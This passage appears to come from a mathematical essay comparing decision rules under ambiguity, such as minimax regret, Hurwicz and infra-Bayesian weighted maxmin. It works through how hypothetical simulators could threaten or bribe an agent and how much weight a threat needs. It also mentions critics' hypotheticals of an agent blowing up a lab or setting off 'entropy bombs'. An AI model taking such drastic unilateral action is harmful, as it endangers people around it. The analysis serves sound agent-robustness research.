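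If the agent can randomise, these switches become gradual. With {N, O} it would obey with probability 2/9, which lowers its largest expected regret from 0.2 to about 0.16. With {N, R} it would obey with probability (r − 0.9)/(r − 0.2). This probability is 1/8 when r is 1, 1/2 when r is 1.6 and about 0.85 when r is 5.

Kosoy originally favoured minimax regret for sets of distributions. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* presents the rule as a game against an opponent called Metanoia, who picks the distribution that maximises the agent's regret. The essay's main example is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown but fixed odds. If the credal set allows nearly any odds, no strategy can guarantee more than the minimum payoff, so maxmin gives no guidance, even after one machine has paid out well many times. An agent that minimises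 regret behaves sensibly, much like a standard algorithm that keeps trying whichever machine could still plausibly be the best. The bandit problem is a version of {N, D} that unfolds over time, and it involves no simulator.

Under minimax regret, an agent that observes something and then reapplies the rule to its updated set may arrive at a different plan from the one it began with. To avoid this, the essay has the agent choose its entire policy in advance. Kosoy later went back to maxmin, partly because the mathematics is considerably simpler.

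Another difficulty is that an act the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose the agent with {N, O} has a fourth act, copying digits all day, which is worth 0 in the ordinary world and 0.8 under O. The best utility under O rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so Work's regret there rises to 0.8. Obey's largest regret is still 0.7, and copying all day has a regret of 0.9 under N. The agent therefore switches from Work to Obey, although it rejects the new act. Maxmin does not have this problem, because an act's minimum utility does not depend on which other acts are available. Someone could therefore steer an agent that minimises regret by adding options as well as hypotheses.

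### The Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, counts the best case as well as the worst. It gives weight t to an act's lowest expected utility over the credal set C and 1 − t to its highest:

$$H_t(a)=t\min_{P\in C}E_P[u(a)]+(1-t)\max_{P\in C}E_P[u(a)]$$

With t = 1 this is the maxmin rule, and with t = 0 the agent looks only at the best case.

With equal weights on the best and worst cases, Work scores 0.9 with {N, R} and Obey scores (0.2 + r)/2, so the agent obeys once r exceeds 1.6. Minimax regret gives the same threshold because, under both rules, the agent obeys when its gain from obeying if R is true, r − 0.9, exceeds its loss if N is true, 0.7. Putting more weight on the worst case raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.9, the agent obeys once r exceeds 7.2.

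The two rules have different thresholds once D is added to the set. D reduces all three minimums to 0, so the Hurwicz rule can rank the acts only by their best cases, and the agent obeys for any r above 0.9. The threshold for minimax regret stays at 1.6. If the set contains N, D and a hypothesis of bliss under which every act brings 10, each act has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10, so the Hurwicz rule ranks all acts equal. D alone causes the same paralysis under maxmin. In the Hurwicz case, the two added hypotheses cause it even though neither gives a reason to prefer any act.

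### Levi's rule

Levi's rule, known as E-admissibility, permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The last column below shows the results of applying it as Troffaes does, after removing acts that another act weakly dominates.

| Credal set | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, equal weights | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {N, D} | all tie | Work | Work | Work |
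| {N, W} | Wait | Wait | Wait | Work or Wait |
| {N, O} | Obey | Work | Work | Work or Obey |
| {N, O, A} | all tie | Work | Work | Work or Obey |
| {N, R}, r = 5 | Work | Obey | Obey | Work or Obey |

With {N, O}, Work is best under some distributions in the set and Obey is best under others, so the rule permits both. The agent no longer has to obey the threat, but the rule gives it no reason to refuse. It needs another way to choose, perhaps a default or a decision by its designers. If it uses the maxmin rule to choose, it will copy digits again.

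Troffaes sees an advantage in E-admissibility permitting fewer acts as beliefs become more definite. Maxmin usually selects a single act even when the agent is completely ignorant. But the same property makes E-admissibility permissive when the credal set is broad. With all six hypotheses in the set, it allows Work, Wait and Obey. It still excludes Wreck, which brings ruin even in the ordinary world, unless the set also contains a hypothesis in which a simulator rewards wrecking.

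A more lenient criterion, maximality, rejects an act only if some other single act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. For {N, O}, Work has already eliminated Wait, which leaves two acts, and maximality and E-admissibility always agree when only two acts remain. With more acts they can disagree. In Troffaes's coin example, maximality permits a gamble that always pays 2.35, but E-admissibility does not. Troffaes points out that an agent could do better by choosing at random between two of the other gambles. If it picks the one paying 4 on tails and nothing on heads with probability one fifth, and otherwise the one paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails, its expected payoff is 2.4 whichever way the coin falls.

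### Reducing the other rules to maxmin

These rules may be less different from maxmin than the table suggests. Kosoy has shown that an agent using the Hurwicz rule chooses as if it used maxmin on a smaller credal set. Let a\* be an act with the highest Hurwicz score, and let P\* be the distribution in C that is best for a\*. Now move every distribution in C towards P\*:

$$C_t=\{\,tP+(1-t)P^*: P\in C\,\}$$

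Because C is convex, C_t lies inside it. The minimum for any act a over the new set is

$$t\min_{P\in C}E_P[u(a)]+(1-t)E_{P^*}[u(a)]$$

The minimum for a over C_t is at most a's Hurwicz score, since no distribution in C can give a more than its maximum. For a\* the two are equal, because P\* is the best distribution for a\*. Since a\* has the top Hurwicz score, no act has a higher minimum over C_t, and any act that ties with a\* there must also have the top Hurwicz score. The Hurwicz rule therefore selects from C every act that maxmin selects from C_t. It may also select others when several acts share the top score, because each may have a different best distribution.

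In {N, O} with equal weights, the Hurwicz rule selects Work, and the best distribution for Work is N. The smaller set contains the mixtures that give O a probability of at most one half. Over this set, the minimum expected utilities are 0.45 for Work, 0.25 for Wait and 0.2 for Obey, so a maxmin agent works. In {N, R} with r = 5, the Hurwicz rule selects Obey, and every distribution in the smaller set gives R a probability of at least one half, well above the 0.146 needed for the reward to change the choice.

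The construction starts from the act the Hurwicz rule has already chosen, so it doesn't help anyone find the right act. The new set also depends on what the agent values. Kosoy is interested in agents whose priors favour hypotheses with short descriptions. If the utility function also has a short description and t is not too small, shrinking the set changes such a prior very little, so the agent loses little by using maxmin throughout. She does not offer this as an argument for the Hurwicz rule, though she notes that its users at least avoid the charge of pessimism.

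Kosoy also says that minimax regret reduces to maxmin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. One way to make this reduction is to subtract the highest utility in each row of the original table from every entry in that row. Row N becomes 0, −0.4 and −0.7, and row O becomes −0.2, −0.2 and 0. Each entry is now the negative of a regret, so maxmin selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is Work, with a minimum of −0.2. Kosoy also describes a more general, unpublished theorem, according to which almost any guarantee one might demand of a policy is equivalent to maxmin over some suitable hypothesis.

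But the reductions do not help a maxmin agent that already holds {N, O}. They work by changing the set or the utilities, and the change depends on which rule the agent is supposed to imitate. If a credal set represents what the agent believes about the world, it is odd for the agent's wishes to determine how probable O can be.

### Which rules allow learning

Kosoy has proposed judging decision rules by whether an agent can learn to follow them. In her set-up, a rule scores a policy by the credal set of outcomes the policy leads to under a given hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is one policy for each level of patience such that, under every hypothesis in the class, the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

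Maxmin and the Hurwicz rule both pass the test for a broad class of environments in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Rules under which a larger set of possible outcomes never lowers the score seem to pass too, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature is cooperating with it. Many other combinations fail, such as the sum of the worst cases for two different rewards. She leaves open whether any further rules pass. If none did, that would be a new kind of argument for maxmin, because the classic derivations of decision rules from axioms do not involve learning. Her test, as stated, does not cover minimax regret, which scores a policy partly by what other policies would have achieved.

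The condition on environments excludes many simulators. A simulator who offers a permanent reward only on the first morning sets a trap, in the sense used in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, and so does one who threatens permanent ruin.

### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesians make use of the fact that maxmin ignores rewards. AXRP introduced the theory partly as a way to handle environments that simulate what an agent will do later and treat the agent better or worse now as a result. In the standard example, Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1. The opaque box holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

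An agent that doesn't know what the predictor did can keep both possibilities in its credal set. Taking one box then has a minimum of $0 and taking both has a minimum of $1, so maxmin takes both, and a reliable predictor will have left the opaque box empty. The trouble is that the minimum for taking one box comes from a case in which the predictor was wrong. Kosoy and Appel remove such cases by attaching an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, to any act that contradicts the prediction:

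| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $100 | Nirvana |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1 |

The minimum is now $100 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. The infinite reward, which nobody expects to receive, only ensures that a mistaken prediction never sets the minimum.

The trick also gives the right answer for hypothesis B, in which a simulator threatens only agents that it predicts will give in. If the simulator threatens an agent that it wrongly expects to give in, the agent refuses and reaches Nirvana. Refusing therefore has a minimum of 0.9 and giving in has a minimum of 0.2, so maxmin selects refusal. The trick doesn't help with O, whose simulator punishes disobedience without predicting anything.

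It can also fail when the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $100 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the second box empty, so it never contradicts the prediction about a full box and never reaches Nirvana. The minimum for the better policy is then only $1, and the agent has no reason to prefer it. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory essays, calls the condition that links the theory's choices to the best ones pseudocausality. Roughly, the environment must not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero.

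Adding a little noise fixes the transparent case. If the predictor fills or empties the box by mistake one time in a hundred, the agent has some chance of showing that the prediction was wrong, and even a small chance of an infinite reward is infinitely valuable. A finite reward must be very large to have the same effect. At that error rate, Nirvana must be worth about $9,800 before the wrong prediction is better for the agent than the right one and so no longer determines the minimum. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats noisy and noiseless versions using a generalisation of probability distributions, and argues that the theory chooses well in problems where the standard causal and evidential decision theories fail.

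An agent that tossed a coin to choose its boxes would contradict either prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite. Kosoy and Appel therefore restrict this version of the theory to deterministic policies. Infinite rewards are also hard to combine with the other decision rules. In Newcomb's problem, each choice reaches Nirvana under one of the two predictions, so any positive weight on the best case gives both choices an infinite Hurwicz score. Under either prediction, the agent could also have reached Nirvana by doing the opposite of what the predictor expected, so both choices carry infinite regret and minimax regret can't distinguish them.

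## Giving hypotheses weights instead of taking one minimum

The decision rules compared so far don't weight the hypotheses, so each one either counts in full or is left out. Infra-Bayesians give each hypothesis a prior weight, which lets an outlandish hypothesis stay on the list with little influence, much as it would for a Bayesian. The agent still considers the worst case, but separately within each hypothesis.

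### Averaging the minimums

Suppose the agent's hypotheses are the credal sets K_1, K_2 and so on, with prior weights z_1, z_2 and so on that add up to one. The value of act a is

$$V(a)=\sum_i z_i\min_{P\in K_i}E_P[u(a)]$$

For each hypothesis, the agent finds the distribution that is worst for a and calculates the expected utility there. It then averages these minimums using the weights. If it pooled all the distributions into one set instead, the value of a would be

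$$\min_i\ \min_{P\in K_i}E_P[u(a)]$$

This is the maxmin rule as before, and the weights play no part in it.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent that can use both operations. They call the weighted combination a classical mixture and the unweighted union a Knightian mixture, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. An agent can nest one kind inside the other.

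Kosoy explained on AXRP that the weighted rule is itself a maxmin rule over a different set. This combined set contains every distribution that can be formed by taking one distribution from each K_i and averaging them with the weights. The lowest expected utility of a over the combined set is V(a), because the choice of a distribution from one hypothesis does not restrict the choice from another. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore still a worst-case reasoner, but every distribution it considers respects the weights. If N, the ordinary world, has weight 0.9 and O, in which a simulator punishes everything except Obey, has weight 0.1, every distribution in the combined set gives O a probability of exactly 0.1, so taking the worst case cannot make O more probable.

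In this small example the agent is a Bayesian, because N and O each give every act a single expected utility, leaving no range of values over which to take a minimum. Aryal and colleagues confirmed the general point in simulations of four bandit problems with two slot machines each. When their infra-Bayesian agent held only one distribution over the possible odds, it exactly matched a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

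The next table compares the two ways of combining the hypotheses from the running example.

| Hypotheses | One minimum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| N, D | all tie | Work |
| N, W | Wait | Work, unless W's weight exceeds 4/9 |
| N, O | Obey | Work, unless O's weight exceeds 7/9 |
| N, O, A | all tie | Work, unless O's weight exceeds 7/9 plus two ninths of A's weight |
| N, R with r = 5 | Work | Work, unless R's weight exceeds 0.146 |

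With weights, the simulator in O can force the agent to copy digits only if O's weight is above 0.778. Adding A, in which a simulator punishes Obey, raises the weight that O needs, so opposite threats now offset each other.

The last row shows a cost, which is that the weighted agent, unlike the maxmin agent, can be bribed.

### An allowance for anything at all

The weighted rule differs from ordinary Bayesian averaging when a hypothesis leaves something unspecified or, in the extreme case, everything. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an agent playing against nature, which chooses the prior. It warns that an unrestricted set of priors can lead to absurd results, because nature could choose a prior on which all rewards are zero. The weighted rule lets an agent keep an unrestricted set among its hypotheses while limiting that set's influence.

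Suppose the agent gives weight 1 − e to one ordinary distribution P and weight e to the set of all distributions. Statisticians call this contamination. Under the second hypothesis, the worst distribution for act a is one on which a certainly leads to its worst possible outcome. Write m(a) for the utility of that outcome, the floor for a. Then

$$V(a)=(1-e)E_P[u(a)]+e\,m(a)$$

and the difference in value between two acts is

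$$V(a)-V(b)=(1-e)\left(E_P[u(a)]-E_P[u(b)]\right)+e\left(m(a)-m(b)\right)$$

If every act has the same floor, the last term is zero, and the agent ranks acts as it would under P alone for any e below 1. With a floor of 0 and e = 0.05, Work is worth 0.855, Wait 0.475 and Obey 0.19. With e = 0.99, the values shrink to 0.009, 0.005 and 0.002, but the agent still chooses Work. Under a single minimum over the same two hypotheses, all three acts would be worth 0.

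Appel reached the same conclusion in reply to a reader of the theory's introductory essay, who worried that a hidden superintelligence might always be waiting to respond to some act with something terrible. Appel considered a hypothesis with weight z_0 on which the agent gets utility 0 whatever it does. This hypothesis adds the same amount, z_0 times 0, to the value of every act, so it cannot affect the ranking of acts. A hypothesis on which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does cannot affect the ranking either.

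The discussion also covered hypotheses that constrain the world too weakly to guide a decision. Suppose the agent knows only that the world is always a legal chess position. Positions where the agent is checkmated are legal, so any move might be followed by checkmate, and this hypothesis alone gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Appel answered that an agent would combine it with more restrictive hypotheses, which would decide the move.

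### Competing demands

Weights protect the agent less against simulators who punish selectively. Appel considered a list of hypotheses of the form "do exactly this sequence of acts or lose". Under hypothesis i, sequence i is worth about 1 and every other sequence about 0. The weighted value of sequence i is then about z_i, the prior weight of hypothesis i, so the agent carries out the sequence whose hypothesis has the most prior weight. Appel accepted this and said that AIXI would depend on its prior in the same way. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that averages over all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones.

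The shortest such list has two entries, like the pair of opposed environments that *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses to illustrate a trap. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 are enough to settle the agent's choice. It makes the first environment's good move every time, even though it assigns a 49.9% probability to permanent failure.

An agent would normally also give some weight to the ordinary world, N, and then the simulators' competing demands weaken each other. Suppose N has weight 0.2 and eight simulator hypotheses have weight 0.1 each. Each simulator wants the agent to copy a different string of digits and ruins it otherwise. Working has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while copying any one string has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. The agent therefore works, even though it gives hostile simulators a total weight of 0.8.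 If all eight wanted the same string, copying it would have an expected value of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the agent would copy it.

Someone hoping to profit from the agent's obedience therefore has to concentrate the weight on one demand. Describing more versions of the same simulator would not help if the versions split the original's weight.

Whoever makes the demand could also ask for less. Suppose copying the string takes only a few seconds, so that Obey is worth 0.899 in the ordinary world instead of 0.2, and is still worth 0.2 under O. The agent now obeys once O's weight exceeds about 0.005. Weighting protects well against large demands, but a person who makes many small ones may still have most of them met.

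### When ruin depends on the act

The contamination formula preserves the ordinary ranking only if every act has the same worst-case value. In another exchange about the theory, a reader imagined a gambler choosing among slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. Appel gave 95% of the weight to the machines working normally and 5% to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whichever machine the agent chooses, so it gambles as if there were no meteor.

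One objection is that some acts, such as saying goodbye, remain worthwhile even if a meteor is coming, so an agent that assumes the worst would spend a lot of time on them. Appel agreed that this is right for an agent with complete uncertainty about the meteor. An agent that weights its hypotheses, however, takes only those precautions that sacrifice little if no meteor comes, such as calling its parents.

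The difference formula shows how little. A precaution b is better than the usual act a when

$$e\left(m(b)-m(a)\right)>(1-e)\left(E_P[u(a)]-E_P[u(b)]\right)$$

With e = 0.05, a precaution must gain more than 19 times as much in the meteor case as it loses in the ordinary case. A phone call that loses 0.001 in the ordinary case and gains 0.1 in the meteor case passes this test. A day of goodbyes that loses 0.4 and gains 0.2 fails it. Under a single minimum, the agent would prefer either precaution to gambling.

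In an earlier example, Obey was selected because it was worth 0.001 under D, while the other acts were worth nothing. By the same calculation, the weighted rule selects Obey there only if D has a weight above 0.9986.

A harder case is an adversary whose power depends on what the agent does. The reader who raised the hidden superintelligence pointed out that it would need energy to do its damage. An agent could protect itself by using up that energy first, and the reader feared that infra-Bayesian agents would set off "entropy bombs" to do so. This kind of hypothesis still affects the agent's choice, because the agent's actions change how bad things can get.

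Appel modelled the problem with two hypotheses. Under the first, with weight z_0, the possible damage grows with the available energy. Under the second, with weight z_1, the world is ordinary. Behaving normally is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Burning energy is worth x_0 under the first and x_1 under the second. Normal behaviour therefore has a value of z_1 and burning has a value of z_0x_0 + z_1x_1, so the agent behaves normally if

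$$z_1(1-x_1)\ge z_0x_0$$

The left side is the value lost by burning energy if the world is ordinary, multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. The right side is the value gained by burning energy if the adversary is real, multiplied by the adversary's weight. If x_0 and x_1 are both 0.3, the condition becomes 0.7z_1 ≥ 0.3z_0. Since the weights add up to one, the agent behaves normally as long as z_0 is at most 0.7. An agent that took a single minimum would burn energy whatever the weights, because burning is worth at least 0.3 and normal behaviour might be worth 0.

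The threshold depends on how much the agent gives up by taking the precaution. If burning energy left the agent with 0.9 under both hypotheses, it would burn energy once z_0 exceeded 0.1. Appel thought a real agent would probably choose a third policy, behaving normally and burning energy only if things started to go wrong. That policy works only if the adversary gives some warning, which a mimic does not.

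### Where the weights come from

The agent adopted a credal set because it had no good grounds for a particular probability, but the weighted rule requires it to assign probabilities again, this time to the hypotheses in the set. If the agent could not defend a probability for O, it is hard to see how it could defend a weight for O.

Kosoy told AXRP that a Bayesian agent has a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. All of its hypotheses are simple enough for it to work with, so it assigns probability one to the false claim that the world is that simple. An infra-Bayesian agent's weights commit it to less because its hypotheses only partly describe the world.

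When readers asked how anyone could justify a prior over such hypotheses, Kosoy suggested starting from a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours shorter ones. No agent could compute with this prior, so the agent replaces each description with a manageable credal set that contains it and gives the set that description's weight. Under this proposal, a hypothesis gets its weight from the simplicity of what it describes, so nobody has to estimate how common hostile simulators are.

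A prior of this kind would make O very improbable. The shortest description of O is probably a description of the ordinary world plus a rule about copying digits. If each extra bit of description halves the weight and the rule takes 20 bits, O has about one millionth of N's weight, far below any of the thresholds above. A sufficiently severe punishment could still make up for this low weight if utilities had no lower bound. But simplicity is a contestable standard, and someone who thinks that simulators are common will not accept that the length of a rule determines how probable O is.

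Kosoy also offered a justification in which the weights can be a way of deciding which hypotheses the agent most needs to do well under, rather than beliefs. If the weighted average of the agent's shortfalls from the best policy is at most 0.01, its shortfall under a hypothesis with weight 0.1 is at most 0.1. For a hypothesis with weight 0.001, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing when utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent accepts weak guarantees for complicated hypotheses because those hypotheses are harder to learn anyway.

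Kosoy noted that an agent that can't settle on one prior could hold a set of priors over its hypotheses. In the running example, this brings back part of the original problem, because the worst prior for Work is the one that gives O the most weight. The agent therefore obeys if even one prior in the set gives O a weight above 7/9.

Experiments can partly show how much harm a wrong weight does, and Aryal and colleagues ran one with two slot machines. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000, while in a safe world it does not. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine pays more often, but it put no weights on the safe and risky worlds and assumed the worse of the two. They compared it with Bayesian agents that weighted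 the two worlds, and measured each agent's regret, which is its total shortfall from the best policy.

| Risky worlds | Bayesian agent's weight on risk | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |

The Bayesian figures are for an agent that always took the machine with the higher expected payoff. In a safe world, each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. Ignoring the weights when they are right therefore adds a lot of regret. The last row shows the opposite error of trusting a badly wrong weight, which makes the Bayesian agent keep returning to the trap.

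The results also suggest how precise the weight would have to be. In the risky world, the reported regrets are consistent with an average loss of 9.6 per pull of the trapped machine. An agent that knew which machine paid better, and weighted the two worlds, should therefore give up that machine once the risky world's weight exceeded 4%. Weights of 1% and 5% would lead to opposite choices, even though someone might call both "unlikely".

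### Worst cases inside a hypothesis

Some critics object to any use of the minimum. One argued that choosing a policy by its worst case is suspicious, because the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average. A person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a plan for the day by how it would turn out if that happened.

Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, so it does not plan for the worst case in this sense. The agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this with logic: the agent assumes the worst world consistent with its theory, and so secures whatever gains it can prove from the theory.

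A similar limit works against simulators. Suppose one hypothesis allows O any probability from 0 to 0.1, and another allows it any probability at all. Work has a minimum of 0.81 under the first and 0 under the second, while Obey has a minimum of 0.2 under both. The agent works as long as the first hypothesis has a weight above about 0.25, so it can act sensibly even when it is quite unsure whether the limit holds.

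The critic's second point was that an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth doesn't know the worst case either. This is also true in Kosoy's theory, where the minimum over a hypothesis guarantees nothing if the true distribution lies outside that hypothesis.

Other critics think that pessimism about the unknown is a mistake. They argue that the parts of the world an agent doesn't understand are mostly indifferent to it. Those parts add noise, which usually makes results worse than they would be with full understanding, but sometimes makes them better. One sceptic imagined an infra-Bayesian agent that understood everything about a physics laboratory except one particle. The agent would treat the particle as an enemy, suspect that the laboratory's badly secured computer was now running a hostile superintelligence, and blow up the building. Weighting the hypotheses makes this less likely,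 since destroying the laboratory is a bad idea under every hypothesis in which the particle is harmless. But the hypothesis that doesn't specify how the particle behaves still treats it as hostile.

A second experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows the effect of that assumption. One machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new probabilities within those ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first machine paid better round after round. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary might be making the first machine look attractive. They concede that a Bayesian who spread its probability evenly over the ranges would also choose the second machine. But if the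 process has no adversary behind it and happens to favour the first machine, the agent earns less than it could.

Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the next round's odds are unknowable or only unknown, and whoever writes the hypothesis decides that in advance. The distinction is awkward for mimics because their intentions are unknowable before the trigger, so a hypothesis that leaves them open makes the agent assume the worst. The agent's protection has to come from hypotheses that do not leave those intentions open.

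Partial descriptions usually do leave them open. For example, a hypothesis that covers only the weather and the price of bread has a minimum of 0 for Work, whatever its weight. For a similar reason, one sceptic of the theory suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need unfeasibly detailed hypotheses to work well, which would remove much of the theory's advantage over Bayesianism.

For simulators, at least, a hypothesis doesn't need much detail. It can cap the total probability of outside interference of any kind at, say, 0.1, without listing the simulators or what they might want. This is contamination with e = 0.1, and in the running example the minimums are 0.81 for Work, 0.45 for Wait and 0.18 for Obey.

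## Bounding the utilities

Capping the weight of outside interference at 0.1 kept Work in first place only because all acts had the same finite minimum utility. That minimum was 0, but a minimum of −100 would also have kept Work first.

If utilities have no floor, the rule no longer ranks the acts. The credal set then contains distributions on which Work, Wait or Obey has an arbitrarily large expected loss. Every act's lower expectation is minus infinity, so all of them tie, including Wreck, which causes ruin even in the ordinary world. Reducing the cap from 0.1 to one in a million doesn't help, because the set also contains distributions with punishments 100,000 times as large, which lower the expectation by the same amount.

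### When punishments outgrow their weights

An agent that gives each punishment its own weight may do better. Suppose one simulator threatens a loss of 2, another 4, another 8, and so on, and that these simulators share a small total weight. If each simulator gets a quarter of the weight of the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each gets half the weight of the one before, every simulator adds the same amount and the total is infinite, however small the shared weight is. The weights must therefore shrink faster than the punishments grow for the expected loss to be finite.

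Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, argued that under the usual simplicity priors, a threat's probability doesn't fall as fast as its stakes grow. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. For the threat to be real, our world would have to be a simulation and the stranger in touch with whoever runs it. In this notation, $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is about 7.6 trillion, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number is far larger still, but it takes only a few symbols to write down. A prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description therefore penalises this threat only a little more than a threat to kill one person.

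Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky, proved a theorem about it in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The theorem applies to an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. The probabilities may be tiny, but they must stay above some positive lower limit that a computer could calculate. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

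The proof uses the largest output produced by any of the first n programs in a list of all programs. This output grows faster with n than any computable function. One divided by the lower limit on a hypothesis's probability is computable, so it grows more slowly. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility whose absolute value is larger than one divided by their probability. Each contributes a term with an absolute value of at least 1 to the expected utility sum, so the sum can't converge.

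de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. If its utility function is unbounded below in a way a computer could detect, every policy has an expected utility that is either minus infinity or undefined, after any finite history. He lists several ways out, such as a smaller class of hypotheses or a utility function that depends on more than the agent's own perceptions, and suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest.

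Both theorems are about expected utility, but the part about losses also applies to the weighted worst-case rule. The prior Kosoy suggested assigns the weight of each complete description of the world to a credal set containing it, and an act's minimum expected utility over that set can't be higher than its expected utility under the description. So if utility is bounded above but not below, and an act's expected utility is minus infinity, its weighted sum of minimums is also minus infinity. The theorem isn't needed for the plain maxmin rule, which ignores weights.

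### Rescaling and clipping

Bounding the utilities does not by itself change the behavior of an agent that takes one minimum over {N, O}. Every utility in those two rows already lies between 0 and 0.9, and the agent still copies the digits of the simulator in O.

Rescaling a wider range to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't help either. Suppose Work originally had a utility of −1,000 under O, and a designer adds 1,000 to every utility and divides by 1,001. In the ordinary world, Work is now worth 0.9999 and Obey 0.9992. Under O, Work is worth 0 and Obey is still worth 0.9992. Rescaling preserves the order of the acts' minimum utilities, so the agent still obeys.

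Clipping can change how the maxmin rule ranks acts. A designer picks a floor, say −5, and counts every worse outcome as −5. If one act has a worst case of −10 and another a worst case of −1,000, the rule prefers the first before clipping and is indifferent between them afterwards. This can help in cases like the earlier bidding war between punishments of −11 and −10, where a floor of −5 makes all three acts tie and neither side gains by describing a worse punishment. But the agent is then back where it was with the original {N, O, A}. Against O alone, the floor doesn't help, because Work has a minimum of −5 and Obey has 0.2, so the rule still chooses Obey.

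A designer who dislikes the tie could use a curve that approaches the floor without reaching it. For example, a loss of x could count as

$$-5\left(1-e^{-x/5}\right)$$

A loss of 10 then counts as −4.32 and a loss of 1,000 as almost −5, so the maxmin rule again prefers the first act. If each hypothesis leads to one definite outcome for each act, no curve that keeps worse outcomes worse can change a maxmin choice, because all the outcomes stay in the same order. Such a curve can change the choice only when a hypothesis involves chance, because the rule then compares average utilities, which the curve changes.

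### How much weight a threat needs

Bounds become useful once something limits the weight of the threat. Let O have weight p and punish both Work and Wait with −L. Obey is worth 0.2 under N and O alike, and Work averages 0.9(1 − p) − pL, so the agent obeys when

$$p>\frac{0.7}{0.9+L}$$

| Punishment L | Weight O needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 |

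For an agent that weights its hypotheses, p is the weight it gives O. For a maxmin agent whose credal set caps the probability of O, p is that cap.

With a floor of −L, a simulator making this demand therefore needs at least the weight given by the formula to succeed. The floor and the cap have to be chosen together. Under the simplicity prior, the 20-bit rule about copying digits left O with about one millionth of the weight. A punishment would have to exceed about 734,000 to compensate, so a floor of −100 gives ample protection, while lowering it to −1,000,000 removes that protection entirely.

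Smaller demands still succeed more easily. If copying lowers the agent's utility by only 0.001 in the ordinary world, a simulator who can punish it with −100 needs a weight of just one in 100,000 to make it comply.

A floor also helps opposite threats to cancel, because it limits the effect of small differences in their probabilities. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that refusing to pay the stranger might just as well save lives as end them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. If that is right, the two possibilities have slightly different weights, and Yudkowsky had already warned that with stakes this large, tiny differences in probability would dominate an AI's other considerations. Suppose O has a weight of 0.00101 and its opposite, A, a weight of 0.00100, and each simulator punishes disobedience with −L. The agent works as long as L is below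 about 70,000. Above that, the one per cent difference between two very improbable hypotheses outweighs the ordinary value of working.

### Promises and upper bounds

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story with a reward. His Pascal has an unbounded utility function that counts happy days, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one such day. A mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for his wallet. Pascal gives him a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet only one, so Pascal hands it over.

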